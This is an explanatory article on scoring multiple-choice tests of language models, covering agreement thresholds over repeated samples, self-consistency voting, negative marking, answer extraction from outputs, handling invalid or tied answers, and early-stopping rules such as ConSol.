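# Agreement thresholds and negative marking in multiple-choice tests of language models

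## What agreement thresholds and negative marks are for

Multiple-choice tests are among the most common ways to measure what a large language model knows. The evaluator gives the model a question and a short list of options, then checks the letter it picks against an answer key. In the simplest version, the evaluator asks each question once, and the score is the percentage of correct answers.

That score doesn't show whether a model would pick B on one run and C on the next. A lucky guess also gets the same mark as a known fact. Evaluators deal with unstable answers by setting an agreement threshold. They ask the same question several times and count the answer only if enough of the replies agree. They deal with guessing through negative marking, which deducts marks for wrong answers, so leaving a question out can score better than guessing. The two methods work well together because a question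 that misses the threshold is treated as unanswered, and negative marking scores an unanswered question above a wrong one.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities. When a setting called temperature is 0, the software always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures give less probable tokens a better chance. A different token early in an explanation can lead to a different answer letter at the end. Each output produced this way is called a sample.

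How much a model's answers vary when a question is repeated depends on the model and the temperature. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked a range of models the same four-option questions ten times each. Llama-3-8B-instruct, a small model from Meta, gave the same letter at least nine times out of ten on 79% of the questions at temperature 0.3, but on only 50% at temperature 1.0. For the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 98% and 94%.

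Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all the variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the main reason. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many users' requests the server is processing together, so the answer to one user can depend on how busy the server is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports similar differences when the type or number of graphics chips changes. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, notes that some reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, do not accept temperature 0. Because evaluators often cannot eliminate the variation, they have good reason to measure it.

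### Self-consistency, and when voting still helps

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses the variation between samples to choose an answer. Its method, self-consistency, is to prompt the model to reason step by step, draw many samples instead of one, and take the most common final answer. This is the top answer, even if it falls short of a majority. The hypothesis is that several sound lines of reasoning lead to the correct answer, while mistakes lead to different wrong answers, so correct samples should agree with one another more than wrong ones do.

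In early tests with 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, and from 85.2% to 88.7% on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions.

Gains of that size are now hard to find among strong models. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, drew five samples from each of eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Voting added less than 2 percentage points for each of the six larger models, and 3.9 and 4.9 points for the two small ones. The larger models gave the same letter all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions, so voting had few disagreements to resolve. The small models did so on only 35% to 45%. The biggest gain among the larger models, 1.7 points for GPT-5, may overstate the benefit of voting. It is measured against a first sample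 that scored 97.3%, but GPT-5 scored 98.8% from single answers in Ku's separate baseline run on the same questions.

Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026), in *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, found a similar pattern on MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects. GPT-4o scored 87.86% with one output per question, 88.64% with five samples and 88.93% with twenty. Scores rose both on questions that need calculation or formal reasoning and on those that mainly need recall. But compute grows in proportion to the number of samples, so a gain of 0.8 points took about five times the compute of a single output, and a gain of 1.1 points took about twenty times. Outside multiple choice, Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, reports gains of 0.4 to 1.6 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 models, in a small study that used a second model to pick the most consistent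 answer instead of counting how often each answer appeared.

These are averages, and the effect of voting varies widely between questions. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) analyses the simplest case, a question with two possible answers. If each sample is independently correct with probability q, a majority of three is correct with probability 3q² − 2q³. Voting therefore raises accuracy from 0.7 to 0.784 when q = 0.7, but lowers it from 0.3 to 0.216 when q = 0.3. With more votes, the probability that the majority is correct approaches 1 if q is above one half and 0 if q is below it.

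With four or more options, the correct answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is more common than each wrong answer. The outcome therefore depends on whether the wrong samples agree with one another. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which a model produces 20 outputs to one question, eight of them correct, and nine drawn at random vote on the answer. The correct answer wins 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong outputs all give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all give different answers. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, so it falls somewhere in between. Gui and colleagues also found that going from 9 votes to 17 added only 0.19 to 0.56 points on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with up to ten options.

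Voting can raise a model's average score while lowering its chance of answering most questions correctly. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages rose because a minority of questions had large gains, up to 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama. Both models were weak on this test, with Llama starting barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so the proportions will not carry over to a model that gets most questions right.

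Voting takes a lot of extra computation to raise a strong model's score by a point or two. Evaluators can also use the vote count to find the questions on which the model's answer is unstable.

### Number-right scoring and negative marking

Most language-model benchmarks use number-right scoring, which gives one mark for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one. A blind guess on a four-option question earns a quarter of a mark on average and can never lose marks, so the best policy is to answer every question. Under this rule, an evaluator who discards shaky answers can lower the score but never raise it, even when there are good reasons to discard them.

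Under negative marking, a wrong answer loses marks and a blank scores zero. The penalty is the number of marks lost for a wrong answer when a correct one earns 1. With a penalty of one third, a blind guess among four options scores ¼ − ¾ × ⅓ = 0 on average, the same as a blank; with a penalty of 1, it scores ¼ − ¾ = −½. Human examiners have long used such rules, which they call formula scoring. Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains that examiners usually tell candidates to omit a question if they would be guessing blindly among all the options, but otherwise to answer even if unsure. According to the Paris School of Economics' *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, candidates leave out more questions when wrong answers lose marks, and this reduces the part of the measurement error that comes from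 guessing. How sure a candidate should be before answering depends on the penalty, which sets the break-even probability at which answering and leaving a blank have the same expected score.

### Skipping and abstaining

A question can go unanswered because the evaluator left it out or because the model skipped it, and discussions of negative marking often fail to distinguish the two.

An agreement threshold lets the evaluator decide which questions to skip. The model answers every time, perhaps without being told that wrong answers lose marks, and the evaluator records a blank if the sampled answers agree too little. The same stored outputs can yield many different sets of blanks, depending on the threshold.

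When the model itself chooses whether to abstain, the prompt has to offer that choice and usually states the marks as well. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), for example, the prompt offers 4 marks for a correct answer and 0 for the word ABSTAIN, and deducts 0.5, 1 or 2 marks for a wrong answer. The researchers had removed the correct option from each question without saying so, so abstaining was the best possible reply. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of scoring schemes from education, likewise defines negative marking for language models as a format in which the model picks one best answer or abstains.

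A good score after skipping is evidence that the evaluator's filter works. It is not evidence that the model would decline to answer on its own, which models seldom do. The literature's terms can obscure this difference. Gui and colleagues, for example, use "abstention" for any output without a valid answer, which may just be a formatting failure.

### Three questions, eight samples each

Suppose an evaluator asks a model three multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and samples eight answers to each. All eight answers to question 1 are the same letter. The answers to question 2 split 5–3, and those to question 3 split 3–2–2–1.

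The agreement share is the fraction of samples that give the top answer. The agreement threshold is the lowest agreement share at which the evaluator counts that answer. Coverage is the share of all questions with a counted answer.

| Question | Split | Agreement share | Threshold of one half | Threshold of three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8–0 | 8/8 = 1.00 | counted | counted |
| 2 | 5–3 | 5/8 = 0.625 | counted | skipped |
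| 3 | 3–2–2–1 | 3/8 = 0.375 | skipped | skipped |
| Coverage | | | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Plain self-consistency has no threshold and would answer all three questions, including question 3, where five of the eight samples disagree with the most common answer. A threshold of one half would leave question 3 unanswered. A threshold of three quarters requires six of the eight samples to agree, so it would leave question 2 unanswered as well.

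The table doesn't depend on which answers are correct. The evaluator can apply a threshold without the answer key, but needs the key to find out whether the threshold is any good. Evaluators hope to use the agreement share as a measure of confidence, meaning an estimate of the chance that the top answer is correct. A model's output can also include a confidence rating, in words or as a percentage, but this is a separate measurement and may differ from the agreement share. Hoshino and colleagues found a moderate correlation between agreement share and correctness on MMLU, ranging from 0.40 to 0.46 for GPT-4o.

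Calibration is how closely such confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers, and measuring it takes many more than three questions. Suppose the samples split 5–3 on each of 200 questions. If the top answer was correct on about 125 of them, an agreement share of 0.625 would be well calibrated. If it was correct on only 80, the share would overstate the model's reliability. The gap can be wide in practice. On the GPQA Diamond questions where Qwen2.5-7B's samples agreed most, Bahuguna found the top answer correct only 52.5% of the time. Even when calibration is poor, a threshold can separate better answers from worse ones as long as accuracy rises with agreement, but answers that meet a threshold of three quarters may not be correct three quarters of the time.

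### The order of the job

The evaluator first has to extract one answer from each raw output accurately, because a misread letter can look like disagreement. They then choose the number of samples and the threshold, and check on questions with known answers that agreement predicts correctness for the model being tested. This is easier with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, than with a closed one, which is available only through its maker's service. Questions on which the samples agree on a wrong answer need separate attention because they pass any threshold. Next, the evaluator sets the penalty and works out how skipping questions affects the score, and may well have to adjust the threshold as a result. Testing whether the model itself abstains when wrong answers lose marks takes a separate experiment, with a prompt that gives it the choice.

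## Extracting one answer from each output

Before counting votes, the evaluator has to reduce each output to a single letter. This can be difficult because a model may write a page of reasoning, name two options, or reach its output limit before giving an answer. Most evaluators use a parser, a short program that searches the text for the answer. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that changing the extraction rule altered the scores of eight of the ten models they tested. The median change was 1.3 points, but the largest was 79.7.

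Parsing mistakes also distort the agreement share. If all eight outputs give B as the answer and the parser misreads three of them, the share falls from 1.00 to 0.625.

### Asking for a fixed format

The simplest precaution is to tell the model how to write its answer, for example "Answer: B". Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, tested how much this helps. They gave eight small open-weight models the questions in MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU. They extracted the answers once with regular expressions (text patterns such as "Answer:" followed by a letter) and once with xFinder, a language model trained to pick out answers.

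| Prompt | Accuracy with patterns | Accuracy with xFinder | Outputs the patterns missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer format | 57.7% | 58.0% | 0.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 57.6% | 60.3% | 8.2% |

With a fixed format, xFinder and the patterns give almost the same score. With step-by-step reasoning, the patterns miss about one output in twelve, and reasoning appears to add 2.3 points when xFinder extracts the answers but nothing when the patterns do.

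A prompt can allow free reasoning and still fix the last line. The prompt in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025), for instance, asks the model to think step by step and finish with "the answer is (X)". Even then, the parser may not recognise the answer. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 open-weight models to end with "Final answer:" and compared pattern-based scores with those from a judge model. The judge agreed with human readers 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice tests, the pattern-based scores were within 0.3 points of the judge's for the four Gemma-3 models, but 23.8 points too low for Qwen-3 32B. Missing final lines explained only 0.5 points of that gap. The rest came from answers that the patterns found but failed to match to the answer key.

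### Reading the letter and matching equivalent answers

A parser should try its strictest rule first. In *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual understanding, the parser checks whether the whole output is one valid letter before it searches for phrases such as "Option A". Looser rules recover more answers but also make more mistakes, since a lone "A" may be the English article. They may also have few answers left to recover. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) used a multilingual version of MMLU, and its two main patterns found an answer in 94.1% of 345,600 responses. A looser rule, for a letter alone on the first line, found one in another 4.3%.

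The parser also needs a rule for outputs that mention several options. Taking the last letter suits models that reason before they answer, as in "A looks right at first, but the answer is B". But it would wrongly extract C from "The answer is B, because it avoids the problem with C". Searching for the last complete phrase of the form "the answer is B" is safer. The parser in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* takes the last match and flags any output that contains different labels. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for small models, instead takes the first letter in the final answer.

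Some outputs give the text of an option instead of its letter, and the parser should treat the two as equivalent. If the letter and the text contradict each other, as in "C. bank" when "bank" is option B, the output has no clear answer. Equivalence is harder to judge outside multiple choice. On one maths problem, Gui and colleagues found four correct outputs that gave 11/2 and nine that gave 5.5. Their parser counted these as different answers, which split the correct vote. The rule for merging answers must not use the answer key, because doing so would favour the correct answer in the vote.

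A second language model can extract answers from outputs that match none of the patterns, but it also makes mistakes. Molfese and colleagues had people label 1,000 outputs by hand and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 100 for perfect agreement. On outputs with step-by-step reasoning, agreement with the human labels was 84.3 for the patterns and about 90 for the extraction model xFinder, compared with 97.0 among the human readers. The researchers also built 1,000 outputs whose reasoning supported one option but whose final line gave another, and 1,000 that endorsed several options. The better version of xFinder marked only 1.9% of the contradictory outputs and 10.9% of the multiple-answer outputs as invalid.

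When an output gave no final answer, xFinder often supplied a letter anyway, and the larger version's letter was usually correct. In a vote, such a letter is worse than a missing answer, because the result then reflects xFinder's ability to answer the question as well as the tested model's.

### Outputs without a usable answer

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) defines invalid responses to include outputs with no letter, outputs with several incompatible letters and no clear final choice, refusals, and letters outside the question's options. "None of these" is also invalid unless it is one of the options. But if the prompt invites the model to abstain, abstaining is valid, and the parser has to record it separately from formatting failures.

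Cut-off outputs need a different remedy, because no parser can find an answer that the model never wrote. One benchmark in the audit by Berriche and colleagues stopped each output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reached a line break while still reasoning, so its outputs came back empty. Fixing this and the related settings raised its score by 85.9 points. Length limits can also cut off outputs before the answer. In *ArgBench* (2026), a benchmark of argumentation, Qwen3-32b hit the length limit before answering on 76% of the items in one group of tasks and 78% in another. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a test of environmental decisions, reports that length limits left about 95% of the responses from two reasoning models unreadable. The researchers let the models finish and then used a separate request to extract the choice, which gave usable answers at least 96% of the time.

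The evaluator should raise the limit for all questions. Rerunning only the cut-off outputs until one finishes would favour short reasoning and could hide that the model struggles with the question.

### Dropping, keeping or pooling invalid outputs

Some invalid outputs will remain, and the evaluator can drop, keep, or pool them. Dropping them removes them from both the votes and the total. Keeping them counts them in the total but not as votes. Pooling them counts all the invalid outputs for a question as votes for the same wrong answer. The table shows the top answer and its agreement share for two questions with eight samples each.

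| Treatment | 5 B, 1 C, 2 invalid | 3 B, 1 C, 4 invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | B, 5/6 = 0.83 | B, 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Keep as no vote | B, 5/8 = 0.625 | B, 3/8 = 0.375 |
| Pool as one wrong answer | B, 5/8 = 0.625 | invalid, 4/8 = 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.75, B counts on both questions if the evaluator drops the invalid outputs, and both questions are skipped if the evaluator keeps or pools them. With a threshold of 0.5, B counts on the second question if the evaluator drops the invalid outputs, but the question is skipped if they keep them and marked wrong if they pool them. Under negative marking, pooling would therefore lose marks on that question, while keeping would leave it blank.

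For an agreement threshold, it is usually best to keep invalid outputs in the total. If seven of eight outputs fail and the eighth answer is B, dropping the failures raises B's share from 1/8 to 1/1. A formatting failure is not evidence that the model is unsure of the answer, which is an argument for dropping failures and a good reason to repair the parser. But the failures that remain after the repair may well be more common on hard questions, where reasoning runs longer. An evaluator who still prefers to drop them should at least require a minimum number of valid votes.

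Pooling can also happen by accident. In the documentation for lm-evaluation-harness, a program for running benchmarks, the page *custom metrics and filters* includes sample code for majority voting that returns the most common string. If the parser writes the same placeholder for every failed output, this code counts the placeholders as votes for one answer.

### How much these choices change the result

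How a study treats outputs with no extractable answer matters little when they are rare. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight reasoning models on four sets of maths and science problems. Their method cuts off each piece of reasoning partway, has the model write the rest again, and gives more weight to answers that reappear. They could not extract an answer from 0.25% of the original outputs and 0.42% of the rewritten ones. The highest failure rate for any model on any problem set was 4.14%.

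At a threshold of 0.75 with eight samples, one invalid output makes no difference, because B needs six votes whether the total is seven or eight. Two invalid outputs can change the result. If each output independently had a 4.14% chance of being invalid, about 4% of questions would have two or more invalid ones.

Extraction can fail often for other parts of the output even when it rarely fails for answers. Iwase and colleagues asked the same models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and could not extract a number 27.31% of the time, often because the model had written a comment before the number.

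Gui and colleagues directly measured how invalid outputs affect voting. Their October 2026 study examines how precisely an evaluator can work out voting accuracy from incomplete records. They used 1,403,520 stored outputs from 24 configurations of recent reasoning models, along with several older collections, and averaged the voting results over every possible set of nine outputs to a question. In the multiple-choice tests, an invalid output took one of the nine places but cast no vote.

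Pooling the invalid outputs instead changed accuracy by at most 0.25 points on SuperGPQA and 0.30 points on GPQA Diamond, where few outputs were invalid. The effect was far larger in a collection of outputs from two older models, where 22.64% were invalid. Pooling lowered Vicuna-13B's accuracy on all ten tasks, by between 7.7 and 49.1 points. The largest drop was on Snarks, a two-option test of recognising sarcasm, where accuracy fell from 68.29% to 19.18%. For OpenAI's code-davinci-002, accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points on nine tasks and by 15.2 points on the tenth.

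Neither Snarks score is very useful without the rate of invalid outputs. Only 28.18% of Vicuna's individual outputs were correct, so the higher score reflects the result of voting among the usable answers rather than how often the model gives a usable answer.

The choice of parser had a large effect on results for MATH-500, a set of maths problems with free-form answers. Gui and colleagues first used a parser that recognises mathematical expressions anywhere in the output, then a stricter one that accepts only the last answer inside a LaTeX box, the usual format for final answers in maths. With the stricter parser, 36.50% of outputs from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had no usable answer, and voting accuracy fell from 54.92% to 37.36%. Missing boxes may not explain the whole drop, because the stricter parser also compared answers as written, without simplifying them.

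The same change barely affected Oat-Zero, a variant of the same model, whose accuracy went from 78.53% to 78.41%. Its lead over the base model was therefore 24 points with one parser and 41 with the other. A strict parser can exaggerate the difference between two models if one of them follows the format less often.

### Breaking ties

Two answers cannot both have more than half the votes, so with any threshold above one half, every tie counts as a skip. With a threshold of exactly one half, both answers in a 4–4 split meet it, and the evaluator needs a rule for choosing between the two letters. Plain self-consistency always needs a tie-breaking rule.

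*Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, drew 16 outputs for each of 1,837 questions and found 49 ties. The researchers chose whichever tied option appeared first among the outputs. Choosing alphabetically would have given a different answer in 26 of these ties, and it is a poor rule because it favours the early letters. Taking the first to appear is as fair as choosing at random if the outputs are independent, and it gives the same result each time the evaluator reruns the scoring.

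*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) suggests handling a tie by either recording no consensus or drawing more samples until the tie breaks. When wrong answers lose marks, recording a skip is more cautious, since at most one of the tied answers can be correct.

### Fixing the rules before scoring

An evaluator who chooses a parser after seeing the scores may unintentionally favour one model. Before scoring, they should write down the answer format, the length limit, the parser's rules in order, the definition and treatment of invalid outputs, and the tie-breaker. The same rules should apply to every model. *AgentVQA* occasionally adapted its patterns to particular models' outputs, which recovers more answers but can favour the models that received the most attention.

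It is best to test the parser by hand on practice questions first. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) checked 200 randomly chosen responses and found that its parser had read 98.5% correctly. An overall figure can hide a model whose answers the parser often misses, so the check should include outputs from each model. If evaluators find a fault after scoring, they can follow *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), which keeps the strict score as the official result and reports a more lenient one beside it to show how many failures came from formatting.

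The evaluator should publish these rules with the results, along with the raw outputs or at least the number of votes for each option and the number of invalid outputs per question. Gui and colleagues calculated that if evaluators record only which outputs were correct, the accuracy of a nine-sample vote on SuperGPQA could lie anywhere in a range 16 to 33 points wide, depending on the model. Adding the number of invalid outputs makes the range 11 to 21 points wide. With the full counts, readers can calculate the accuracy exactly and see how a different threshold would change the result.

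## Choosing the number of samples and the agreement threshold

Once the parser has reduced each output to a letter, the evaluator chooses how many samples to draw per question and how many of them must agree. The evaluator has to choose the two numbers together, because requiring four of five samples to agree is a very different test from requiring eight of ten, even though the share is the same.

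### How often a guess passes

A threshold should at least exclude blind guesses. Suppose a model guesses each of four letters with probability ¼, independently in each sample. A particular letter then appears exactly j times in n samples with probability C(n, j) × (¼)^j × (¾)^(n−j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples out of n.

If a model guesses blindly among four letters in each of five samples, a particular letter appears three times with probability 10 × (¼)³ × (¾)² = 8.8%, four times with probability 1.5%, and five times with probability 0.1%. Only one letter can reach a threshold of three or more, so the evaluator adds the probabilities of all counts that meet the threshold and multiplies by four to cover every letter. Blind guessing passes 41% of the time at 3 of 5, 6.3% at 4 of 5 and 0.4% at 5 of 5.

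Requiring a simple majority of five samples is therefore weak protection against counting guesses. If the model guessed blindly on 100 questions, the evaluator would count about 41 answers, and about 31 of those would be wrong.

Models can often rule out some of the options, which makes guesses harder to detect. The table gives the chance of passing the agreement threshold for a model that guesses among four options, one that chooses evenly between two, and one that gives one particular letter 75% or 90% of the time.

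| Rule | Guessing among four | Torn between two | Favourite letter, 75% | Favourite letter, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 41% | 100% | 90% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 6.3% | 38% | 63% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.4% | 6.3% | 24% | 59% |
| 6 of 8 | 1.7% | 29% | 68% | 96% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.01% | 2.1% | 24% | 74% |

Raising the threshold from 4 of 5 to 5 of 5 rejects more guesses, but it also rejects many answers that the model gives 90% of the time. Moving from 4 of 5 to 6 of 8 rejects more guesses and keeps more of those answers, but it requires three more samples per question.

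### The sampling error of an agreement share

The agreement share estimates the true share, p, which is how often the model would give that letter with unlimited samples. The standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true share of 0.75, that is 0.19 with five samples, 0.15 with eight, 0.10 with twenty and 0.04 with a hundred. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. If a letter chosen in advance appears in six of eight samples, the 95% confidence interval for its true share runs from 0.35 to 0.97.

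The agreement share is also biased upwards, because the evaluator picks the top letter after seeing the votes. With five samples and four letters, at least one letter must repeat, so the share is at least 0.4. For a model guessing evenly, the share averages 0.50, twice the true share of 0.25.

Small samples also allow only a few distinct thresholds. With five samples, the share in agreement can only be 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, so thresholds of 0.65, 0.7 and 0.8 all require four samples to agree. Five samples allow three thresholds above one half, eight allow four, ten allow five and twenty allow ten. A threshold of three quarters means 4 of 5, 6 of 8 or 8 of 10, which blind guessing would meet 6.3%, 1.7% and 0.17% of the time, respectively.

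All these figures assume the samples are independent. A commercial service may store an answer and return it if it receives the same question again, and ten copies of one stored answer would look like perfect agreement.

### The 9-of-10 rule

That risk is partly why Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) used only open-weight models to test a strict threshold in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*. They called a model SURE of a question if at least nine of its ten answers were the same letter, and UNSURE otherwise. They reported the coverage, which is how many questions were SURE, and how often the SURE answers were right.

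Pinhanez and colleagues used MMLU-Redux, which has four options per question, and MedQA, which has 1,273 five-option questions from the US medical licensing exam. They ran both tests at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They count 26 models, but eight took both tests, so only 18 are distinct. Most have 2 to 8 billion parameters, and three are much larger. In the prompt, which appears in the longer version of the study, they asked for the letter first and an explanation afterwards. Most runs stopped after three tokens, so in those runs the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

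| Test and model | Average accuracy of single answers, 0.3 | SURE answers right, 0.3 | Coverage, 0.3 | SURE answers right, 1.0 | Coverage, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux: Llama-3-8B | 59% | 81% | 53% | 94% | 11% |
| MMLU-Redux: Llama-3-8B-instruct | 65% | 73% | 79% | 86% | 50% |
| MMLU-Redux: DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 49% | 55% | 74% | 71% | 34% |
| MMLU-Redux: Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 81% | 98% | 83% | 94% |
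| MMLU-Redux: Qwen2.5-72B-instruct | 83% | 84% | 96% | 88% | 87% |
| MedQA: MedLlama3-v20 | 74% | 75% | 96% | 76% | 88% |
| MedQA: Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 72% | 74% | 88% | 79% | 61% |
| MedQA: Llama-3-8B | 51% | 53% | 72% | 41% | 25% |
| MedQA: BioMistral-7B | 37% | 34% | 75% | 20% | 35% |

On MMLU-Redux, raising the temperature has much the same effect as raising the threshold. The model's answers vary more, so only those with a high probability still appear nine times out of ten. At temperature 0.3, Llama-3-8B's SURE answers cover 53% of the questions, and 81% of them are right. At 0.7 they cover 25% and 93% are right, and at 1.0 they cover 11% and 94% are right. Over the same temperatures, average coverage across the nine small models on this test falls from 69% to 46% to 32%.

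The higher accuracy comes with fewer correct answers. At temperature 0.3, Llama-3-8B's SURE answers are correct on 43% of all questions and wrong on 10%. At 1.0, they are correct on 10% and wrong on 1%. Raising the temperature therefore cuts wrong answers by 9 percentage points and correct answers by 33. Whether this improves the score depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

For the larger models the rule changes little, since they are SURE of most questions and repeat most of their mistakes.

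The results on MedQA are less encouraging. A higher temperature helps the two best medical models a little but makes SURE answers less accurate for most of the weaker ones. BioMistral-7B's SURE answers are right less often than its answers overall. A rule that works for a strong model may well fail for a weak one on the same test. The correlation between a model's average accuracy and its accuracy on SURE answers is between 0.76 and 0.91 on MedQA. On MMLU-Redux it is 0.70 at temperature 0.3 but only 0.08 and 0.18 at the higher temperatures.

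Some of the MedQA figures look like scoring errors. Llama-1-7B was SURE on 16% to 20% of the questions at every temperature, and almost none of those answers were right. Even a model that always gave the same letter should be right about a fifth of the time on a five-option test. The scoring may have treated unreadable outputs as a single shared answer. The tables also contain other mistakes. Two Granite models of different sizes have identical results on MMLU-Redux, and the figures in one row for Llama-3-8B-instruct on MedQA contradict each other.

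### What passing 9 of 10 shows

Pinhanez and colleagues chose a threshold of nine out of ten by calculating how high a guesser's fixed success rate must be for it to reach a given count practically every time. The required rate was 0.93 for six out of ten, which they thought too low, and above 0.9999 for ten out of ten, which they thought excessive. For nine out of ten it was 0.99, so they describe a model that passes as having "0.99-consistency".

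A model that gives one answer 99% of the time passes with probability 0.99¹⁰ + 10 × 0.99⁹ × 0.01 = 99.6%, but less consistent models often pass too. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time passes 74% of the time, and at 80% it passes 38% of the time. If a test had equal numbers of questions at 99% and at 90%, more than two in five of the SURE questions would be at 90%.

If nine out of ten answers match, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true share of matching answers is at least about 0.61. This lower bound rises to about 0.74 if all ten match. To show a true share of at least 0.99 with the same confidence, the evaluator would need 299 identical answers in a row.

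The definition also confuses correctness with consistency. The imagined guesser succeeds by being right, but the test only checks whether the answers match, so a model that repeats the same mistake also counts as SURE. The 9 of 10 threshold is still a reasonable filter, since it rejects almost all blind guesses and 98% of even splits between two options, but passing it doesn't establish the level of consistency in its name.

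### Stopping once the vote is settled

Under the 9-of-10 rule, an evaluator can sometimes stop before drawing all ten samples without changing the result. If the first three answers are all different, no letter can reach nine, and if the first nine are the same, the threshold has already been met. Stopping early helps most when the model is unsure. A model guessing evenly among four options would need about four samples on average, whereas a model that always gives the same answer would need nine, or six of the eight under a 6-of-8 rule.

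To save more samples, the evaluator has to accept some risk of stopping on the wrong answer. Checking the agreement share after each sample and stopping once it reaches the threshold gives a guess many chances to pass. Suppose the evaluator plans to draw up to ten samples and, from the third onward, accepts an answer as soon as at least 80% of the samples drawn so far agree on it. A blind guess among four options would pass nearly 10% of the time by the fifth sample, compared with 0.17% of the time if the evaluator always drew ten samples and required at least eight to agree.

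In *ConSol*, Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025) try to control this problem with the sequential probability ratio test, a method from 1945 that clinical trials use to stop early. They use it to test whether the two most common answers are equally likely or the leader is slightly more likely. Each vote for the leader raises a running ratio, and each vote for the runner-up lowers it. Sampling stops when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, where α is the intended chance of declaring a leader when there is none and β is the intended chance of missing a real one.

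With conventional settings (α = 0.05, β = 0.10 and a leader that takes 60% of the votes for the top two answers), the limit is 18 and each vote for the leader multiplies the ratio by 1.2, so even a model that always gave the same answer would need 16 samples. Lee and colleagues found such settings impractical. They set the leader's share to 50.01% and β to 0.949976, which lowers the limit to about 1.0005, and the ratio reaches it when the leader is three votes ahead. The test also has a lower limit for concluding that there is no leader, but it cannot reach that limit within the maximum of 256 samples.

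In practice, *ConSol* stops at a three-vote lead, which takes very little compute. The table compares it with 40-sample self-consistency on OpenAI's o3-mini at low and medium reasoning effort and on GPT-4o-mini.

| Test and model | Accuracy, 40 samples | Accuracy, *ConSol* | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, o3-mini low | 68.2% | 66.7% | 86.2% |
| AIME 2024, o3-mini low | 70.0% | 80.0% | 63.9% |
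| AIME 2024, o3-mini medium | 90.0% | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini | 94.2% | 93.5% | 88.6% |

AIME, a US maths contest, had only 30 problems that year, so the 10-point gain amounts to three problems. The savings are more convincing than the differences in accuracy.

The 5% error rate, however, does not hold after the change in settings. If a model gives two answers equally often, one of them will eventually get three votes ahead, after nine samples on average, and so count as the leader. If the split is 60–40, the less common answer gets three votes ahead first with probability 0.4³/(0.4³ + 0.6³), or 23%. If the split is 75–25, the probability is 3.6%.

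An answer can also lead in votes but have a low agreement share. On one AIME problem, *ConSol* stopped after 63 samples, with nine votes for the top answer and six for each of three others. The top answer was correct, but its share was only 14%, so a model using any ordinary agreement threshold would have skipped the question.

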